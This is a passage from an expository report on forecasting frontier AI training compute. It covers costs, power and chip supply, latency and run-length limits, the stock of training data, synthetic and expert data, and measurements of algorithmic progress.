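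International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters face a similar problem. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for them, because a group with a modest, unmonitored cluster might be able to train a dangerous model. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Nesov replies that what matters is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a similar model would still need about 10^26. A compute threshold would then still be of some use today, but algorithmic progress would continue to make it less useful.

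### Longer construction times

Schedules help forecast training compute because large projects take years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips involves almost no delay, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and one with its own power plant, at $10–30 billion, takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

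These delays may slow growth because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They can invest in one step, see what the resulting models earn, then decide on the next. As each step takes longer, investors wait longer to see whether the last one paid off. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push the date to about 2035.

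Growth at the leading developers has not slowed yet. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much in 2026 as in the previous year, and Anthropic has been growing faster. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion may also be ahead of earlier forecasts. Epoch AI expected it in 2025 to arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's 2026 data show 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

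Money may become the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors, who may want more proof of returns. If projects do take longer, though, forecasters would get more notice, because a site that takes five years to build is visible five years ahead.

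### Replacing the chip count at fifteen years

No construction schedule reaches 2041, and extending the growth of training compute for fifteen years soon implies runs that cost more than the world economy produces. The usual substitute starts from what a society could afford:

**training compute = national income × share spent on one run × operations per dollar**

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) extrapolated spending to estimate when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US output in 2021, a threshold taken from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. The cost of 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022 had grown about threefold a year, which gave a date of 2032, with a 90% interval from 2031 to 2036. But among the 25 largest of these systems since late 2015, cost had grown only about 1.6-fold a year. The paper's best guess,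 which used the slower rate and a higher starting cost, was 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062. Over fifteen years, the two growth rates lead to spending levels that differ about 20,000-fold.

The third term, operations per dollar, is the chips' peak speed per dollar of purchase price, multiplied by utilisation and by their working life in seconds. The 2023 study assumed 35% utilisation, a two-year life, and a doubling of chips' speed per dollar every 2.5 years. The table below starts from today's 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar and assumes a US economy of $40 trillion in 2041.

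| | Share of US output | Cost of the run | Operations per dollar double every | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001% | $400 million | 4 years | 4 × 10^27 |
| Middle | 0.03% | $12 billion | 2.5 years | 5 × 10^29 |
| High | 1% | $400 billion | 2 years | 5 × 10^31 |

The low and high cases differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Hardware prices account for a factor of 13 and the share of output for a factor of 1,000. If Nesov's illustrative 3 × 10^26 is right, Fable cost roughly the low share of output, so the low case assumes that the share stops growing. The low case yields less than twice the compute that the chips at New Carlisle could produce in 100 days in the worked example.

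Forecasters can infer little from total AI investment about the share of compute that developers will put into a single training run. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* adds up plans by five companies to spend $660–690 billion on infrastructure in 2026, or about 2% of US output. Yet training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, several thousand times less. The share in 2041 will depend on whether larger runs still improve models more than experiments, reinforcement learning or serving more customers would. The amount developers can spend will depend on what AI earns by then, so forecasting compute also requires forecasting AI's economic value.

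## Checking the compute forecast against power, chip supply and training time

A forecast based on spending or past growth can call for a training run that would need more electricity, chips or time than will be available. Epoch AI checked for this in its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. The largest runs then took about 5 × 10^25 operations, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate gives about 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030. Epoch AI estimated how large a run the supply of power, chips and data would allow, and how far latency, the unavoidable delays within a run, would limit its size.

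### From operations to gigawatts

The power that a run draws is:

**power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead**

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network, cooling and power distribution bring peak demand to about 1,700 watts per chip, about 2.4 times the chip's rating. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 operations. At 1,700 watts per chip, their peak demand is about 27 megawatts (MW).

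The number of chips a future run needs can be calculated from the compute forecast. Suppose a developer wants to perform 2 × 10^29 operations in 216 days, three times as long as Meta took, using H100s at 40% utilisation. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

- The run needs 2 × 10^29 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 18.7 million seconds), or about 13.4 million H100s.
- At 1,700 watts each, they would draw about 23 gigawatts (GW).
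- If the chips of 2030 do four times as much work per watt, the run needs about 6 GW.

Epoch AI also arrived at 6 GW, by scaling up from Llama's training run. The 2030 run is 5,000 times as large, but better chips cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and a longer run by a factor of three. Each of these reductions is a forecast. If the run had to finish in 100 days, for example, it would need about 12 GW.

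### Power and chips in 2030

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power available to a training run spread across several sites, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of US data centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might hold a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, which gives 8 GW.

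This method subtracts one large forecast from another, so small changes in growth have a large effect on the result. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable for total capacity. With ordinary computing still at about 60 GW, 10% growth would leave roughly 12 GW for AI, and 30% would leave more than 130 GW.

Power plants are cheap compared with the chips they supply. Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant with carbon capture costs up to $2,500 per kilowatt, while the H100s that would use that kilowatt cost about $17,000. Time is a harder problem than cost. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new plants in the US were waiting about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically took about ten years to build.

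Epoch AI expected chip shortages in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and in high-bandwidth memory. It was less concerned about silicon wafers, because the two million H100s projected for 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It projected that output would grow by 30–100% a year, then allowed for competition between developers and for the chips needed to serve existing models. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations.

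### The latency limit

Extra chips can't remove the latency limit. Training software handles tokens in batches, and it must finish one batch and update the parameters before it starts the next. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. A run therefore takes at least:

**minimum time = batches × layers × delay per layer**

Epoch AI estimated a delay of about 120 microseconds per layer when all the chips that must coordinate are in one server. If a model has 1,000 layers and trains on 60 million tokens per batch, the rumoured batch size of GPT-4, each batch takes at least 0.12 seconds. A nine-month run can therefore process at most about 190 million batches, or 1.2 × 10^16 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula 6ND gives a ceiling of about 4 × 10^31 operations.

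Such a large run would have to coordinate chips in many servers, which could raise the delay to about 400 microseconds and lower the compute ceiling to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. The ceiling falls by a factor of eleven when the delay rises by a factor of 3.3 because, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled a three-month run in more detail. With ordinary links between servers, utilisation starts to fall above about 10^28 operations because chips spend more time waiting for data. The fastest links available in 2024 would raise this threshold to about 10^30, and no three-month run could exceed about 10^31. A run of 2 × 10^29 is therefore possible, but it would need the faster links or more time to keep its chips busy. Better hardware might raise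 the limits by up to a factor of 100. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and it may be hard to do either without making training less effective.

Considering all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit reached and chips the second. The low end of its range for power is a tenth of that figure, so by its estimates there was a real chance that power would hold the trend back. Epoch AI did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, also from Epoch AI, puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so 5 GW of servers would cost about $220 billion.

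### How long a run can usefully last

A developer short of power could use fewer chips and train for longer. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so at some point a run that started later will overtake the long one.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 24 months, and that improvements in hardware and algorithms together quadruple effective compute per dollar each year. Each run uses only the chips and methods available on the day it starts. If a run that starts now produces one unit of effective compute per month, it produces 24 units by the release date. A run that starts after 15 months lasts only nine months but produces 5.7 times as much per month, for a total of 51 units. A run that starts after 21 months produces only 34 units, because just three months remain.

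In general, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date produces an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the continuous rate of improvement. That amount is largest when L = 1/g. In the example, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, so the best length is 0.72 years, just under nine months.

Epoch AI published this model in 2022. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI's researchers, restates its results with updated rates. If only hardware improves, no run should last longer than 42.6 months. Adding algorithmic progress cuts the limit to about ten months, and adding growing budgets as well cuts it to 5.4. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the limit from hardware and algorithms alone would fall from about ten months to under five.

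The model describes developers' behaviour poorly. Among 95 past runs, the average chip was already about two and a half years old. Longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones, as would be expected if developers were trading hardware quality for training time. New chips come out only every year or two, so a short delay often gains nothing. A developer can also reuse its chips after a run, or change methods partway through. Still, the longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeds only the tightest limit. Six months is a reasonable working maximum, though Epoch AI's 2030 study allowed up to nine, and its calculation for a 5 GW campus assumed more than 300 days.

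### Two other estimates for 2030

Epoch AI later forecast power demand with EPRI, an American electricity research institute. They divided the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in run length. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold. They expected run lengths to grow more slowly than before, because developers want to try new ideas quickly, and they forecast power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Over five years, those two rates give results that differ by a factor of four, as do the ends of their forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030.

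*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolated the size of the largest single sites. The power needs of the leading systems had doubled about every year since 2019. It projected that by June 2030 the largest would contain two million chips and need 9 GW, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. That is 4,500 watts per chip, because each would do about ten times the work of an H100. Using the H100's 1,700 watts per chip would give only 3.4 GW.

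The three estimates agree well on how much training computation a gigawatt can support. In 216 days at 40% utilisation, the 9 GW system could perform about 3 × 10^29 8-bit operations, nearly the same number per gigawatt as in Epoch AI's 2024 study. But this agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI's researchers worked on all three estimates and used much of the same data.

A training run may also use less power than its site can supply. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. If that ratio held, the largest run in 2030 could use about 1 GW, well below the Epoch AI and EPRI range, even if a 9 GW site existed.

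### Power and supply by late 2026

Single sites have grown about as fast as these forecasts implied. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. The largest site in March 2025, the first Colossus, needed about 300 MW. The power of the largest site has therefore grown 2.1-fold a year, or slightly more, since the 300 MW includes cooling. Epoch AI's range for one campus in 2030 started at 1 GW, which New Carlisle has reached about four years early.

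Power has not yet limited most final training runs. A 100-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s draws about 49 MW, a twentieth of New Carlisle's capacity. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that.

Chip output has also stayed within the projected range. In Epoch AI's model, the number of chips produced grows 30–100% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, so the computing power produced grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024 is in the upper half of that range. But in a 2026 report, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists advanced packaging as a bottleneck, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines.

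Projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it does not measure AI's demand. Some American developers are avoiding the wait by building gas generators on site, which the IEA expects to supply 15–27 GW to data centres by 2030. On-site generation also faces delays. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to be reliable. Only about a fifth of these American projects have started clearing land or building.

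In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average of 114 GW, compared with 55 GW in 2025. A 6 GW run lasting all year would use about 5% of the total. There should be enough electricity for such a run, but its developer would need a large share of the world's AI capacity.

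The IEA's projection has also been stable. Earlier in 2026 it was 950 terawatt-hours, close to the path published in 2025, even though investment had boomed since then. The IEA says this is because bottlenecks made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Shortages can therefore make the near-term total easier to forecast, since demand can surge without changing it much.

Finding 6 GW in one place is harder. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA's November outlook counted 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW. The average is a little over half a gigawatt, so a 6 GW run would need the capacity of about eleven average sites.

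### Training across several sites

A developer can draw power from several local grids at once by splitting a training run between sites. This is possible because the chips need to share results across the whole system only once per batch, when the sites combine the parameter updates each has computed from its part of the batch. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus.

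The distance between data centres limits the size of a training run surprisingly little. Epoch AI considered a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 kilometres connecting data centres across the United States. If each update takes two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, there is time for about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 operations, far more than the power supply would.

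The amount of data to send matters more. For a model of 16 trillion parameters, sharing one update through a single modern network switch would take about five seconds, limiting a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But sites can use many switches and fibres in parallel, and Epoch AI expected the connections of 2030 to allow at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

Splitting a training run across sites means no single site has to supply all the power, though the developer still has to control enough sites and free them from other work at the same time. OpenAI seems to be moving towards many sites. In 2024 the press described its Stargate project as one campus of up to 5 GW. By May 2026 it had about 7 GW of planned capacity, according to Quartz (2026), and Abilene is only one of its locations. If linking sites becomes routine, the size of the largest site will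 no longer limit the largest run, and forecasters will have to estimate each developer's total capacity instead.

### Limits for 2028 and for 2040

For 2028, these checks leave a fairly narrow range for the largest feasible training run. The 100-day run at Meta's Hyperion calculated earlier would use about 1.3 × 10^28 operations, close to the largest run expected if compute grows fourfold a year from 2024. A generous upper limit is about 10^29 operations, roughly eight times as many, if one developer linked Hyperion to QTS Cedar Rapids and used both for 200 days in 8-bit. Some sites that will matter in late 2028 may not be visible yet, because the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Those sites will still depend on memory, turbines and grid connections that take time to expand.

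Epoch AI's range for power across several sites already spanned a factor of 100 when looking six years ahead. By 2040, builders could replace nearly everything that limits a run today, including the transmission lines. The United States added about 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, so there is a precedent for adding far more power than one 6 GW run would need.

Physical limits rule out some forecasts for 2040. If the largest site kept doubling every year from 1 GW in 2026, it would need about 1,000 GW by 2036, nearly as much as the entire US generating capacity of about 1,200 GW. That growth will almost certainly slow before then, but this limit leaves open whether the largest run in 2040 will draw 10 GW or several hundred. Chip efficiency adds to the uncertainty, because over fourteen years the work done per watt would grow about 32-fold at 28% a year but about 111-fold at 40%.

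The latency limit is no more certain over distant horizons. It arises because today's models process batches and layers in sequence during training, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that a drastic change in architecture or learning algorithm could invalidate their results.

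## Forecasting how much data is needed and where it comes from

Forecasters have warned since 2022 that developers would run out of text for training language models. They predicted fairly well how much text developers would use, but mostly failed to predict which kinds of data would become important.

### How many tokens a run needs

The demand for text follows from the formula C = 6ND and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio N is D/20, so C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D², and therefore:

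**D = √(C/0.3)**

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so a compute forecast that is off by a factor of 100 puts the token estimate off by a factor of only 10.

The forecaster must also guess the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Training at k times the Chinchilla ratio uses √k times as many tokens as training at the Chinchilla ratio with the same compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that recent models with downloadable parameters used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or 400 tokens per parameter.

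| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 400 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6 trillion | 26 trillion |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 82 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 260 trillion |
| 10^28 | 180 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 3,700 trillion |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It trained on 33 trillion tokens using about 10^25 operations, which is nearly six times the tokens that the Chinchilla rule gives for that much compute. But if all the parameters count, the model trained on close to the rule's 20 tokens per parameter.

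A smaller model also brings savings in reinforcement learning, when the model has to write out many attempts at each task. How far developers exceed the rule is a business decision and hard to predict. In June 2024, for example, Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, trained on 26 tokens per parameter, and Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, trained on 96, according to Epoch AI's data.

The amount of text in a token varies somewhat between models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training its model on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer puts more text in each token than most do, so the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with other models' tokenizers.

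### How much human text there is

The best-known forecast of a data shortage is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022). They estimated the stock of high-quality text by adding up digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assuming that these would make up 30–50% of a good training set. That gave about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. The largest training sets were doubling every 16 months, so they forecast that developers would use up this stock around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

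Training sets did pass 11 trillion tokens in 2024, when Databricks' DBRX used 12 trillion and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion, but nobody ran out of text. The forecast was right about demand but defined high-quality text too narrowly.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimate for two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections of books and papers, which made the usable stock about five times as large. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The median date for using it all moved to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers trained at five times the Chinchilla ratio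 of tokens to parameters, the date would be 2027, and at 100 times it would be 2025.

By late 2026, DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens were only about a ninth of that 300-trillion-token stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their totals, but a model trained with 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would use about 82 trillion tokens even at 400 tokens per parameter. If the largest disclosed training set keeps doubling every 16 months, it will reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030.

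A much larger run could reach that point sooner. At 400 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, which the chips at New Carlisle could perform in about two months. The developer would probably choose a lower ratio, since the largest models tend to be closer to the Chinchilla rule. It could also keep adding parameters without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could improve models as much as using about 100 times more compute, before the gains levelled off.

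For its 2030 estimate, Epoch AI counted images, video and audio as well as text. It assumed there were about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, at 22 tokens per image or second, or roughly 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the total amount online, it estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need 800 trillion tokens, so power and chips looked like tighter limits than data.

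That conclusion depends on how much a model learns about language and reasoning from video, and Epoch AI found little research on this. Developers do train on images at scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports training on about 15 trillion mixed image and text tokens, on top of the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2.

### Repeating the same text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how far repetition can replace new text. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over a fixed set of text, and compared each with models that saw only fresh text. If a model with repeated text performs as well as one trained on U_eq fresh tokens, the value of a repeated token is:

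**value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)**

Here U is the number of unique tokens and D is the total including repeats. A repeat value of 1 means repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means they are worthless. On a second pass the value was 0.87 to 1.02. The average value of repeats fell to 0.5 after four or five passes when the model saw up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

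If each repeated pass counts on average half as much as a pass over fresh text, five passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over three times as much fresh text, because the four extra passes count as two. Ten passes are equivalent to 5.5 times as much. The first figure is within the range of two to five that Villalobos and colleagues had assumed, and the second is slightly above it.

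The harm from repetition grew almost in proportion to (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the amount of unique text. Repeating the same text therefore harms a larger model more. In further runs with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for frontier developers, whose models are far larger and whose supply of web text barely grows.

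Changes to training can help models learn more from a small amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained larger models on repeated data, with much stronger penalties on large parameter values, and averaged over several models. With unlimited compute, this combination would match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. The experiment used only 200 million tokens, so it is weak evidence about training sets 100,000 times larger.

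### Text written by models

Models can easily write enough text to train on, but it helps only if another model can learn something useful from it. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, several times the 2022 estimate of all high-quality human text.

Training on model-generated text can cause model collapse. A model's output contains fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than the text it learned from, and the next model trained on that output loses more of them. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed, repeating this process over several rounds made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic, though mixing in human text reduced the damage. Developers still take the risk seriously. DeepSeek, for example, filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to avoid model collapse.

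When a model rewrites human text, the facts still come from the original. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites BeyondWeb, a project that reported 7.7 times faster training after systematically rephrasing web documents. Models learned much more efficiently from existing text, but rephrasing adds little new information about the world.

Checking a model's outputs can add new information to the training data. A model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and software can discard those that fail the tests. This works best in mathematics and code, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

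Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to replace human text entirely. In its scenario, an existing model writes the training text for a new model that will use ten times as much training compute. Earlier work suggested that letting the older model reason step by step, with ten times the usual compute per answer, would raise its output to the new model's level. If both models follow the Chinchilla rule and the new one has N parameters, the older one has about N/3.2. Writing a token normally takes about two operations per parameter, so writing D tokens with the extra reasoning would take 2 × (N/3.2) × 10 × D operations, or about 6ND, which is about as much compute as training the new model.

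If this is right, a shortage of text would double the compute needed for a run, which is a small error for a compute forecast. The estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range for 2030. Outsiders can't easily check how much synthetic data developers already use, because many entries in a February 2026 *Synthetic pretraining tracker* give no figure for its share.

### Paid experts and practice environments

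In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues dismissed paying people to write more text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

This still looks like an uneconomical way to enlarge a pretraining set. The research firm SemiAnalysis has reportedly estimated that AI companies spend single-digit billions of dollars on human-made data. At $100 an hour and the same typing speed, $5 billion would buy 120 billion words, less than half a percent of DeepSeek's training set. Companies pay for this data because a model can learn things from a mathematician's worked proof that are rare on the web. So expert data replaces very little text by volume, and a forecast in tokens captures almost none of its value.

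The 2024 study also suggested that developers spending more on data than on compute would be a sign that data had become the bottleneck. That has not happened; OpenAI alone plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Practice environments, which supply tasks and a way to score the results, resemble a stock of text even less. The model writes its own attempts, so the supply of tokens has no fixed limit. *Kimi K2* describes large-scale generation of practice data for tool-use tasks, followed by reinforcement learning in both real and simulated environments. For its successor, K3, Kimi trained nine specialists by reinforcement learning and released the sandbox software in which they practised. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 data forecast, left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, which builds such environments.

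The three Claude Sonnet versions had nearly equal pretraining loss but rising capability scores, which suggests how much developers can gain without better text prediction. These gains are limited by the number of good tasks, the reliability of the scoring and the compute for the attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran short of practice tasks before GPT-5. Nobody has a standard unit for counting environments, so forecasters have no equivalent of the 300 trillion token estimate for text.

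### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by the fall in compute needed to reach a given performance, so it includes gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer". *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further, claiming that a large fraction of the supposedly algorithmic progress of the previous three years came from data. Developers' figures rarely separate gains from data and gains from algorithms. For example, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency includes the effects of better data as well as a new architecture.

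*Pretraining progress is mostly data* directly compared the gains from newer data with the gains from newer model designs. It took a public model design and a public data set from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

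If those gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over six years. By this measure the gains overlap heavily, so dividing progress neatly between data and design is misleading.

Data may also matter less at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they benefit most from filtering. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to repeat what is left dozens of times. Many design improvements also matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable, a benefit that cannot appear in a run of 10^19 operations. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favours some data sets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code and patents, did worse than the much smaller set from 2019.

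*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the design changes it tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. Together, these changes explained only about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Better data could account for part of the rest, but so could improvements whose benefit grows with compute.

Repeating the crossed experiment at larger scales would help settle this. At 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, so all 49 combinations of design and data would cost about $700,000, before any tuning. If data still accounted for most of the gain at a thousand times the original scale, and on harder tests of coding and reasoning, the claim would be much stronger. The experiment should also include synthetic and expert data, because the data sets tested so far are mostly different selections from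 the same web pages. New kinds of data might keep improving results after better selection from a fixed stock stops helping, as it eventually must.

### Data two years and fifteen years ahead

Forecasts of the quantity of training data have a good record so far. The largest training set in 2022 had about 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens. Doubling every 16 months would have brought that to about 17 trillion tokens by mid-2026, when the largest disclosed set had 33 trillion. That is within the range implied by Villalobos and colleagues' uncertainty about the growth rate.

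They were much less accurate about the kind of data. Their 2022 paper listed better automatic filtering among the developments that might upset the forecast, and within two years it had done so. The 2024 version named synthetic data as a promising route, but judged the gains from data selection "modest" and mentioned learning from interaction only briefly. The two versions listed most of the possibilities but gave little indication of which would matter.

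For 2028, a forecaster can reasonably assume the mix of filtered web text, synthetic text, expert work and practice environments that developers already use. A run of 1.3 × 10^28 operations, the size that Meta's Hyperion site could support, would need about 210 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and about 470 trillion at five times that ratio. The second figure exceeds the central estimate of the stock, so a developer training at the higher ratio would have to make up the difference with synthetic text or images, or spend more of the compute on reinforcement learning.

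The low and high compute cases worked out earlier for 2041, 4 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^31 operations, imply about 115 trillion and 13,000 trillion tokens. A 12,500-fold range in compute becomes a 110-fold range in data. The supply of human text should change slowly, since it depends on population, internet use and how much people write. Even if the stock kept growing at the 7% a year estimated in 2022, it would less than triple in fifteen years.

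These figures depend on the assumption that a system in 2041 still learns mainly by predicting text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues noted that a different source of information might become dominant if systems can explore and experiment in the real world. The number of experiments such a system could run might matter far more than the amount of text.

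## Measuring algorithmic progress and projecting it

A developer in 2028 will get more out of each operation than a developer in 2026, because methods and data will have improved. The size of this gain is harder to forecast than hardware, because developers can't order algorithms two years ahead as they can hardware, and because estimates of past algorithmic progress range from about 2x to 60x a year.

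### From a performance level to a yearly rate

The simplest way to measure the rate of algorithmic progress is to compare the compute that models from different years need to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an early finding by Hernandez and Brown that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, took 44 times less compute by 2019. That is an improvement of about 1.7x a year over seven years.

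Language models seldom reach exactly the same level, so researchers have to adjust for differences in size and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D. They then assumed that a year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors:

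**loss = E + A/(N × nᵗ)^α + B/(D × dᵗ)^β**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly gains in how efficiently models use parameters and data. E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training compute is about 6ND, so algorithms alone multiply effective compute by n × d each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is 2.8x a year. The usual figure of 3x a year comes from this estimate. The 90% interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year, though they were sceptical of the fast end.

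At the central rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, though no comparison in the data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

This estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and stops just before developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning. To measure newer models, researchers need a broader measure than loss, but most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models answer nearly every question correctly.

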